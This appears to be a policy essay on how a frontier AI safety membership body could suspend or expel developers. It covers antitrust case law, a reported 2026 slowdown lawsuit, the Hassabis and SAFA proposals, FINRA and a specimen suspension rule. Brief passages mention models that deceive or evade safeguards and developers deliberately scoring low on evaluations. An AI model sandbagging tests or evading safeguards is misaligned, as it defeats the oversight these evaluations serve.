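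Even a firm decision may achieve little unless outsiders act on it. Unilever hurt IOI more by cancelling contracts than the RSPO could have with a notice on its website, and Pate's letter mattered because an insurer, co-owners and a regulator could respond to it. Most companies removed from the Compact face no such outside pressure.

Five cases cannot prove a general rule, particularly when they come from such different fields and were chosen for their unusually good public records. A private warning that worked would not appear in those records, so the cases may understate the effect of private pressure. The three features also tend to occur alongside others, such as a strong regulator or a public that already cares about the issue, any of which might partly explain the outcomes.

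Of these outside parties, insurers are currently the least likely to help with AI, at least with its most serious risks. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects existing policies to cover most of the small accidents that AI systems have caused so far. But those policies almost certainly exclude nuclear harm, failures of critical infrastructure and acts resembling war, and they cap the payout on any single claim. An insurer that would not have to pay for a catastrophe has little reason to raise a developer's premiums when a membership body suspends the developer for ignoring catastrophic risk.

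## May competing companies lawfully exclude one of their number?

American competition law usually lets a membership body expel a company if the company can still compete outside it and the body has a legitimate reason for the rule. The members take a much bigger legal risk if they also agree to stop supplying the company. This is a problem for an AI safety body, because the penalties most likely to worry a frontier developer are also the most likely to be illegal.

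### What makes an exclusion a group boycott

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A cloud company is generally free to refuse on its own to rent computers to a developer it considers reckless, but if three cloud companies agree to refuse, they have organised a group boycott. Expulsion from a membership body raises the same issue, because those who vote for it usually work for the expelled company's competitors.

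Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without letting the companies argue that theirs did no harm. They judge most others by their effect on competition, an approach known as the rule of reason. Which approach a court uses often decides the case. A private claimant who wins receives three times its losses, so an illegal expulsion that cost a developer $200 million could cost the other members $600 million plus legal fees.

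The Supreme Court took the stricter approach in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). The Guild's members designed and made women's clothes, and they refused to supply any shop that stocked copies because they wanted to stop rivals from selling cheap ones. More than 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, over half of them only because the Guild threatened to cut them off. The Guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, and fined members who broke its rules.

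The Court held that the scheme was illegal even if copying was wrongful under state law, and that the FTC was right not to hear evidence that the boycott was reasonable. It also objected to the Guild acting as an "extra-governmental agency" with its own courts and punishments. An AI body therefore can't assume that a boycott is lawful just because the target deserves it or a careful tribunal has established the facts.

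*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) is much more encouraging for membership bodies. Northwest was a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers. Non-members could buy from its warehouse at the same prices, but only members received a share of the profits as a rebate. In 1978 the members voted to expel Pacific, which had received about $10,000 in rebates that year. Northwest said the reason was Pacific's failure to report a change of ownership, while Pacific said it was expelled for keeping its own wholesale business.

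The Court decided that courts should not automatically condemn an expulsion unless the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something essential for effective competition. A cooperative needs reasonable rules to function, and removing a member that breaks them may not harm competition. By the same reasoning, an AI body could expel a developer for withholding an incident report, as long as the developer could still compete effectively from outside.

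### Notice and a hearing

Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, relied on private telephone lines to members of the New York Stock Exchange. In 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect him and refused to tell him why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court said that such an order would ordinarily be an automatic violation of antitrust law. The Exchange's duty under federal securities law to regulate its members might have excused a justified order, but not one issued without giving Silver notice, an explanation and a chance to reply.

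Northwest had not given Pacific a hearing either, and the Court held that this did not by itself make the expulsion illegal. The lack of a hearing mattered in Silver's case because the Exchange claimed that its regulatory duties excused its conduct. A private AI body has no such duties unless a legislature imposes them.

A hearing would still be sensible. An unexplained expulsion looks like an attack on a rival, whereas a written finding gives the members evidence of their real reason. Some laws also reward or require fair procedure:

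- The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 guarantees the rule of reason for the standard-setting work of bodies whose procedures are open and balanced and include a right of appeal. If such a body has notified the authorities, it pays only actual damages instead of triple. The companies that take part in it do not share this protection.
- California, where several of the leading developers have their headquarters, requires fair procedure from some private associations. In *Pinsker v. Pacific Coast Society of Orthodontists* (1974), its supreme court held that a professional society had to tell a rejected applicant why it had turned him down and let him respond, because membership mattered so much to his career.

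### Safety as a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, and that badly designed buildings and bridges could kill people. AI companies make a similar argument when they warn that a race makes everyone careless.

The Supreme Court held in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that companies may not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition improves quality and safety as well as price, and only Congress can decide otherwise.

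A safety rule can still be lawful if its defenders can show that it makes competition work better. Hospitals can't easily test whether a model's safeguards work, so a reliable label would help them choose between suppliers. The members of an AI body could make that argument, but they could not argue that patients would be safer if hospitals had fewer suppliers to choose from.

Experts disagree about how far this principle extends. One contributor to *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition specialists by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, suggested that the engineers' case arguably stops courts and agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants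 de l'IA veulent ralentir*. His argument would bring safety within the Court's test by treating a catastrophe as a loss of output, but the companies would have to persuade a judge that the catastrophe was a real prospect and that their agreement made it less likely.

### Two invented expulsions

Suppose six frontier developers run a safety body whose members may display its label. An external auditor finds that one developer, Delta, released a model without running the tests it had promised. After a hearing, the others expel Delta and withdraw its right to display the label, but everyone remains free to do business with Delta.

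Delta would probably lose a lawsuit. It can still rent computers, train models and sell them to anyone, so a court would very likely follow *Northwest* and look at the effects of the exclusion. Delta would then have to show harm to competition in general, which is harder than showing that it lost some customers. The members could reply that the label would mislead buyers if a company that skipped the tests could keep it.

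The members would have a harder case if major customers bought only labelled models, because the label would then start to look essential for effective competition. Pacific's rebates were worth about $10,000 a year, whereas in the earlier suspension model, membership had to be worth about $204 million a year to restrain a large developer. A benefit as large as the second figure doesn't make expulsion illegal, but it gives Delta a far better argument.

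Now suppose the members also agree not to sell Delta any computing services until they readmit it. This is realistic because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all belong to the Frontier Model Forum and run three of the largest cloud businesses. Delta might be unable to train its next model. The members would be using their control over supply to punish a rival, as the Fashion Guild's members used theirs to punish shops, and a court could well condemn the agreement without considering Delta's missing tests.

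The FTC would probably take an interest too. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, thinks the biggest competition risks in AI lie in chips, electricity and construction rather than in the models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He worries that companies with market power over those inputs could use it to squeeze developers.

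Each cloud company could still read the body's published finding and decide alone whether to keep Delta as a customer. But if all three cancelled their contracts a few days after a members' meeting, Delta would have good reason to suspect an agreement. The body could reduce this risk by publishing its findings and forbidding members to discuss how they will respond as suppliers. Customers could also react independently, as Unilever apparently did when it cancelled its contracts with IOI.

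### The request for a waiver

The main dispute of 2026 concerned an agreement to slow down rather than an expulsion. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that developers had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wanted the government to mediate or at least enable talks between rival developers. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

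It is unclear how narrow the waiver would be. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) says it would let competitors discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Letting companies compare test results would change little, but letting them agree on release dates would allow one of the main things competition law exists to prevent.

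OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, reportedly said that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver for those talks (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Chief executive Sam Altman also wrote that OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption. This contradicts Amodei less than it seems to, because Lehane was referring to conversations about safety, while Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate their pace.

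Ferguson, speaking for himself rather than the FTC, was hostile to the request. He said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, and he thought they wanted barriers against new competitors. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepted that AI needed guardrails but objected to a few companies deciding who could help write them. The state newspaper China Daily similarly complained of a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

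The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, suggested that existing law could allow cooperation on safety and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the Department and the FTC explained that companies could normally share technical information about cyber threats. Because the statement deals with technical information, it would be a good guide for sharing a newly discovered attack on a model's safeguards. It does not cover companies' output or strategic plans, which makes it a poor guide for agreeing on when to release a model.

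The Department was also considering new guidance. Under an existing procedure, a company or association can describe a planned arrangement and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the Department intends to challenge it. An AI membership body could submit its expulsion rules before it had to use them. Most of the Chamber's contributors favoured help of this kind over a formal exemption, and one stressed that the replies would have to be prompt.

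A letter or waiver from an agency would protect the companies only from that agency. Customers, state governments and an expelled member could still sue, though a court might find the agency's view persuasive. The White House had encouraged the companies to meet, but that would not help them much, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that officials' informal approval does not make an illegal agreement lawful.

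Only a statute can give companies full protection. The Defense Production Act already offers them a legal defence for some voluntary agreements that the government has approved, but it covers only threats to national defence. The attorney general must also find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the agreement's purpose.

### The lawsuit over the slowdown

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in northern California on 18 September. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and claim that the companies agreed to slow development and that this reduces the value of a subscription.

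The plaintiffs rely heavily on the events of 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals within hours. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

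The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Both concessions are sensible, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, and American law generally protects joint lobbying even when the companies hope to gain from the result.

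Endorsing a rival's essay is fairly weak evidence of an agreement. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they found messages in which the companies promised each other to delay particular models. The July statement helps them less than it may seem to, because it called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. But it suggests a motive, since a company under pressure not to slow down alone has reason to want its rivals to slow down too.

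The first reported ruling was procedural. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported 16 November). That decision does not settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether it was illegal.

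### Pace and membership

The lawsuit is about an agreement on pace, which limits what companies develop or sell. A membership rule determines who may belong to a body and what they must do to stay. An AI safety body could have strict membership rules without limiting its members' pace, but a badly written membership rule could easily limit pace too.

A body might use expulsion to enforce a rule that members complete certain safety tests before releasing a model, or a rule that they release only one frontier model a year. Under the first rule, a developer that finishes the tests in a week can release its model the week after, but the second may delay the same model for months, however safe it is. The second rule limits output directly, and expulsion would enforce that limit. A court could object to the second rule even if the expelled company lost only a label.

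John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies created unnecessary legal trouble by talking about a slowdown. According to Clubic, he suggested that they could have emphasised developing safety protocols together, with slower releases only as a consequence. This framing matters legally because courts are more willing to accept a restriction that is reasonably necessary for a legitimate joint project, which lawyers call an ancillary restraint. Testing could be such a project, but the members would have to show technical reasons for the length of the tests. If they added a three-month waiting period after every test, they would need to explain what work they did during those months.

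### The European position

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition. The European Commission's guidelines on horizontal cooperation, revised in 2023, explain how the ban applies to standards that competitors write together. A standard normally raises no concern if any competitor may take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and outsiders can use it on fair terms.

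An AI body that could expel members for breaking its rules would probably fail the condition about compliance. Failing it would not make the body illegal, but the Commission would have to look at the body's actual effects. The guidelines are much stricter about using a standard as part of a plan to exclude competitors. They give the example of a manufacturers' association that presses others not to sell products that don't meet its standard. Members cutting off Delta's computing services would be close to that example.

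The guidelines are more lenient toward some standards on sustainability, a broad category that includes the environment and human rights. They do not list AI safety as an example, and a standard qualifies only if all interested competitors can help write it. An invitation-only accord would have difficulty meeting that condition.

European law also penalises agreements that limit safety improvements. According to Clubic, the Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for working together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreeing not to cut them further than the law required. An AI accord would face a similar risk if its members agreed to run only the tests on its list, so it should set a minimum and leave every member free to do more.

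## What rules are proposed for a frontier AI membership body?

The main proposals for a frontier AI membership body give far more detail on what it would test than on how it would suspend or expel a company. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made the best-known one in July 2026. The body he proposed would begin with voluntary reviews of new models and could later keep failing models off the American market. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own body, without the government oversight Hassabis had wanted, and had not decided who could join.

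### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, suggested in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most capable models. He stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August and now chairs DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

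The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", wherever its developer was based and whether or not the public could download it, and its developer would count as a "Frontier Lab". Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum's criteria, these thresholds would be measurable, so an applicant's competitors would have less room to keep it out.

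At first, developers would voluntarily share their models for review "up to 30 days before release", so a company that handed over its model two days before release would arguably comply. Reviewers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

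The proposal contains no rule for suspending or expelling a developer. In the second stage it may not need one, because a developer whose model failed would lose American sales of that model regardless of its standing with the other companies. In the first stage, a developer that refused a review would lose very little. Hassabis told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that being a Frontier Lab would be a "prestige kind of asset", but the benchmarks alone confer that status, so a developer could presumably keep it while refusing to share anything.

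Moving from one stage to the next would also change developers' incentives. A company wants its model to score above the threshold while the designation brings only prestige, but if the model is near the threshold, the company may prefer a score just below it once the designation brings a compulsory test. Hassabis wants the body to develop secret tests so that developers cannot train their models to do well on them. The body would also need a way to detect deliberately low scores.

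A review tied to release can also come too late. The intrusion at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was evaluating its agents, and developers increasingly use unreleased models for their own research. Hassabis's plan would, however, let the body coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs if the danger seemed serious enough.

### How FINRA admits and removes firms

Hassabis named the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds and partly runs to set and enforce rules for its own members. It oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and is itself supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA.

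A new firm applies with a business plan, its accounts and details of its owners and managers. FINRA's staff interview the applicant and assess it against 14 standards. Some are nearly numerical, such as having enough capital, while others require judgement, such as whether supervisors have suitable experience. FINRA can admit the firm, admit it with restrictions or refuse it, and normally has 180 days to decide. A refused firm can appeal within FINRA and then to the SEC.

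For most serious breaches, FINRA's enforcement staff bring a case before a panel that usually consists of a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can censure, fine, suspend or expel a firm. It can also bar an individual from working for any member, which stops the people responsible for a breach from moving to another firm. The firm or person can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

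FINRA has a quicker procedure for a firm that fails to hand over information. It sends a written notice and suspends the firm 21 days later unless the firm complies or asks for a hearing. If a suspended firm does not ask for reinstatement within three months of the notice, FINRA expels it automatically. FINRA only has to show that the firm did not answer, much as the UN Global Compact only has to check for a missing report.

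These penalties work because a brokerage cannot do business outside FINRA, whereas a frontier developer could leave a voluntary body and keep selling its models. Suppose a brokerage earns $20 million a year and could save $1 million by neglecting to supervise its staff. Suspending its whole business for a month would cost it about $1.7 million, so a 60% chance of suspension would be enough to deter it. Expulsion would cost it $20 million in the first year alone, so a 5% chance would be enough.

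Compulsory membership also brings legal limits. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the Constitution probably did not allow a private organisation to put a firm out of business before a government agency could review the decision. An AI body with power over the American market would probably need similar government supervision. A purely private body would avoid this problem, but mainly because its expulsions would matter much less.

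FINRA is an imperfect model for other reasons too. It and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, partly because he ran it through an investment advisory business that FINRA had no authority over. An AI body that reviewed only released models could similarly miss problems in unreleased ones. FINRA has thousands of members, so when it expels one, customers can find another broker without much trouble. If an AI body had six members and stopped one from selling its models, millions of people might lose a product they used every day, and the body would face great pressure to reverse its decision.

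### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing a standards body before Amodei published his September essay on slowing down. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the work was under way, The Straits Times reported. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

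The original idea included government oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body, but the draft did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

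李 lists four planned functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before deployment
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- certifying independent auditors.

The last of these could give SAFA some real power. Because the White House Accord leaves auditors' qualifications open, a SAFA certificate could become the usual qualification. An auditor might then lose most of its clients if it lost its certificate, whereas a developer that lost its SAFA membership would keep its customers. So the first organisation to suffer from a SAFA suspension could easily be an auditor.

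In September, the working group had also not agreed whether SAFA should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests some of them. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, but its membership rules and scope were undecided. The planners expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round, and to include them if their models became capable enough. Stan adds that the reports set out no enforcement powers.

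If only the three founders belonged to SAFA and voted on discipline, two direct rivals would judge the third. Independent leaders might help. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a majority of independent members on his proposed board. The people under discussion to lead SAFA included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in Biden's White House. Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, was a possible scientific adviser. She is well qualified, but she would have to stay out of any decision on certifying METR or its competitors.

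SAFA was probably not operating by early December. A news aggregator reported in early October that SAFA had launched, but neither the companies nor a major news organisation seems to have confirmed this. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article from the start of December, describes the leading companies' latest calls for regulation and concludes that the previous 11 weeks had produced no real enforcement. The companies' own target allowed for a launch in early 2027, so they had not yet missed it.

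SAFA may also have a rival in the regular meetings of the White House Accord's signatories, who include the three companies behind SAFA. If both groups write rules for reporting incidents, a company that dislikes one set could follow the other. SAFA would then struggle to suspend that company for a breach the accord's signatories did not recognise.

### Company responsibility and open models

Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, with no private or public body governing the industry. Zuckerberg's signing of the White House Accord a few days later is compatible with that view, because under the accord each company sets up its own controls and rivals have no say in whether those controls are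 good enough.

Zuckerberg's approach has some merit, because a company knows its own systems best and a common standard can spread a common mistake. Six developers using the same list of tests could all miss a danger that one of them might have noticed by choosing its own. But his approach works only if companies have good reason to prevent the harm, and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it. A body that set only minimum standards would meet part of his objection.

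李 reports a different worry among developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They fear that SAFA would become a barrier to entry and that they would find it hard to take part in writing its standards. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made a similar complaint about Amodei's later proposals for legislation. Ya Libnan quotes him as saying that the proposals would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

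Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A $5 million review would take 0.025% of the annual revenue of a company that earned $20 billion, and 10% of the revenue of one that earned $50 million. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models would spare most small companies, and fees proportional to revenue would help a small company that built a very capable model.

But there is also a strong safety argument for reviewing open-weight models before release. Hassabis expects developers to fix serious weaknesses found after release. A company can fix a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't change copies that other people have downloaded. The review before release may be the only chance to stop an open-weight model from spreading a dangerous ability. Hassabis would give open-source developers seats on the board, which seems fairer than exempting their models.

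### The case for a federal agency

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would place evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit how quickly developers could use AI to improve AI, and link progress at the frontier to progress on safety. Amodei wants the government to have the final say, and Axios compares the agency he has in mind to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

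Government agencies or licensed third parties would do the compulsory testing, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the proposal by Anthropic's head. Unlike Hassabis's pre-release review, the rules would cover models that a company trains and uses internally. The government could block the training or use of a model in certain circumstances.

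Amodei argues that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. If he is right, better rules can't solve this problem for a membership body, because it has no authority over a company that leaves. The body can warn customers that a developer is careless by suspending it, but it can't stop the developer from training another model.

Amodei suggests a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days voluntarily. The shorter voluntary period is not necessarily hypocritical, since a company loses ground by waiting only if its rivals don't wait too.

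A federal agency might struggle to hire specialists on government pay, and a president who disliked its decisions could try to replace its leaders. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that the success of a regulator like FINRA would depend on the details of its design, and the same is surely true of an agency. Some politicians think neither a FINRA-style regulator nor an agency would go far enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

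A membership body could also write technical tests and update them every few months, while a government agency decided whether a developer that failed them could release its model. This is roughly how FINRA and the SEC divide their work, and it is closer to Hassabis's original proposal than to SAFA.

### Pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) focuses on what should happen after a test finds something dangerous. Developers would evaluate their models, and one whose model failed would pause certain research and development. The other developers would hear about the result and pause related work too. They would then study the danger, put precautions in place, and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

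Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pausing scheme for AI developers. The first is voluntary and relies on public pressure. In the second, developers agree with each other to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any one of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires them to run tests and to pause if a model fails.

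The main attraction of pausing together is that a developer has less to lose by finding a problem. A developer that had to stop alone could lose customers to its rivals, so it might prefer not to look very hard. If everyone stops, its competitive position stays about the same. But a false alarm also stops everyone. If six developers each tested two models a year, and each test had a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a danger, there would be a 46% chance of at least one unnecessary industry-wide pause every year. A second test before the others had to stop would considerably reduce that chance.

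Expulsion would be a weak penalty in this scheme, because a developer that refused to pause would probably be glad to leave. The agreement would need another penalty, such as a forfeited deposit, or the legal requirement in the fourth version. Alaga and Schuett identify antitrust law as a major obstacle, and the lawsuit over the supposed slowdown of 2026 suggests that their concern was justified.

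### California's SB 813

California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced Senate Bill 813 in 2025. It would let private organisations certify AI models and give developers a legal incentive to seek certification. The legislature later amended the bill, so the original version is better read as one possible design than as a guide to current law.

In that version, a private organisation could apply to California's attorney general for permission to certify models. It had to submit a plan for keeping the models' risks acceptable and show that it was sufficiently independent of the AI industry. Approval lasted three years. A developer later sued over an injury or property damage could use the certificate as a defence.

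A developer could lose this protection if the organisation withdrew a model's certificate. The attorney general could withdraw the organisation's own approval if it submitted a misleading plan, repeatedly failed to follow its plan, lost its independence, relied on methods that technology had made obsolete or certified a model that caused significant harm.

Supervising the certifiers is important because careless developers will tend to choose the most lenient one. The threat of losing its approval gives that certifier a reason to be more careful. But withdrawing approval because a certified model caused harm could be too severe, since even a good certifier with 50 clients might eventually approve one model that causes an accident. If it lost its approval, the other 49 clients would need to know whether their certificates were still valid.

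Under Amodei's proposal, by contrast, developers could still be sued even if they followed all the new safety rules, InfoCom reports. This keeps pressure on developers to do more than the minimum, but it also means that a certifier could not punish them by withdrawing protection from lawsuits, which would be the most valuable benefit it could take away.

| Design | Who is covered | Who judges | What a company could lose |
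|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Firms that trade securities for the public | FINRA, with SEC review | The right to do business |
| Hassabis, first stage | Developers above benchmark thresholds | The standards body | Very little |
| Hassabis, second stage | The same developers | The standards body, with legal backing | American sales of the model |
| SAFA, as of September 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | Not set out |
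| Coordinated pausing | Participants, or all frontier developers if the law requires it | Evaluators or a shared auditor | Development time, along with everyone else |
| SB 813, as introduced | Developers that seek a certificate | Private certifiers that the attorney general approves | A defence against lawsuits |

### A specimen rule

None of the AI proposals sets out a complete procedure for suspending a member. The following rule is an illustration that no organisation has adopted. It covers only missed deadlines, which are the easiest breaches to establish.

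1. **Entry.** A developer may join if it shows the panel test results from a recent frontier model, a published safety framework and an external auditor's report on whether it follows that framework. The panel gives written reasons if it refuses.
2. **Duty.** Every member publishes its auditor's main conclusions by 31 March each year.
3. **Notice.** If a member misses the date, the body's staff write to it within seven days. The member then has 21 days to publish the conclusions or explain the delay.
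4. **Panel.** Three people with no job, contract or investment connecting them to any member hear the case. Members do not vote on it.
5. **Finding.** The panel publishes its decision and reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
6. **Suspension.** The member loses its vote and may not use the body's label. It must still pay its fees, keep its safety commitments and share incident reports.
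7. **Return.** The panel ends the suspension within 14 days of confirming with the auditor that the published conclusions are accurate. Until it does so, the suspension continues. A member that has not qualified to return after a year is expelled, but may apply again.
8. **Business.** Each member decides alone whether to buy from or supply the suspended company, and members do not discuss those decisions.

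Suppose a developer called Arbor publishes nothing by 31 March 2028. The staff write to it on 5 April. Arbor replies that its auditor needs more time, and the panel hears both of them on 10 May. It learns that Arbor did not hire the auditor until February, although the work normally takes four months. On 20 May the panel publishes a finding against Arbor and suspends it. Arbor publishes the conclusions on 15 June, the auditor confirms them, and the panel ends the suspension on 29 June, after 40 days.

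The panel's only difficult judgement was whether to accept Arbor's excuse for the delay. It might well have done so if the auditor had fallen ill. The hearing and written reasons also give Arbor the fair procedure that some laws require, and leaving the vote to outsiders makes it harder to claim that Arbor's competitors wanted to get rid of it.

This penalty can be fairly small and still work if Arbor wants to return, because it would have to publish the audit anyway. If the audit costs $4 million and Arbor can earn 10% a year on its money, delaying the audit by six months saves only about $200,000, so the label would not have to be very valuable to outweigh the saving. But leaving for good would save Arbor the full $4 million every year, and the label would have to be worth more than that to keep Arbor in.

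The label could matter to staff as well as customers. Amodei claims that other companies became much more interested in a safety practice after a few job candidates told them it was why they had chosen Anthropic. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but a developer competing for a small number of researchers might well care about a public suspension.

The rule does not suspend Arbor for a bad audit, because that would give Arbor a strong reason to choose a lenient auditor or argue over every sentence of the report. Under this rule, a member could publish terrible results every year and keep its label, so the body would need a second rule for serious problems that a member fails to fix. Applying that second rule would require much more judgement and a longer hearing.

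### Why incident reports should continue

A suspended company should keep sending and receiving incident reports, because cutting it off would hurt members that did nothing wrong. Suppose six developers each find ten ways to get past a model's safeguards every year, and half of these methods also work on the other developers' models. If one of the six, Arbor, is cut off, it misses 25 useful warnings a year, and the other five developers miss five each, for another 25 in total.

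Arbor's reports may also be more useful than usual during its suspension. A company that has neglected its audits could have more undiscovered problems, and other companies would want to hear about any that affect them. If Arbor lost access whenever the panel ruled against it, it might start withholding information as soon as it received a notice.

The body could keep the reporting system separate from its other activities, with its own staff and a rule that companies share only technical details. Arbor would then still receive warnings while suspended but lose its vote on new standards. Continuing to share warnings also makes it harder for Arbor to argue that its rivals are denying it something essential for competition.

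The one exception should be a company that leaked other members' reports or used them to attack a rival's systems, since it would be reckless to keep sending that company the full details. The staff could instead send it instructions for protecting its own model, without explaining how the attack works on other models. The company would still have to report its own incidents, and the panel could make this a condition of its return.
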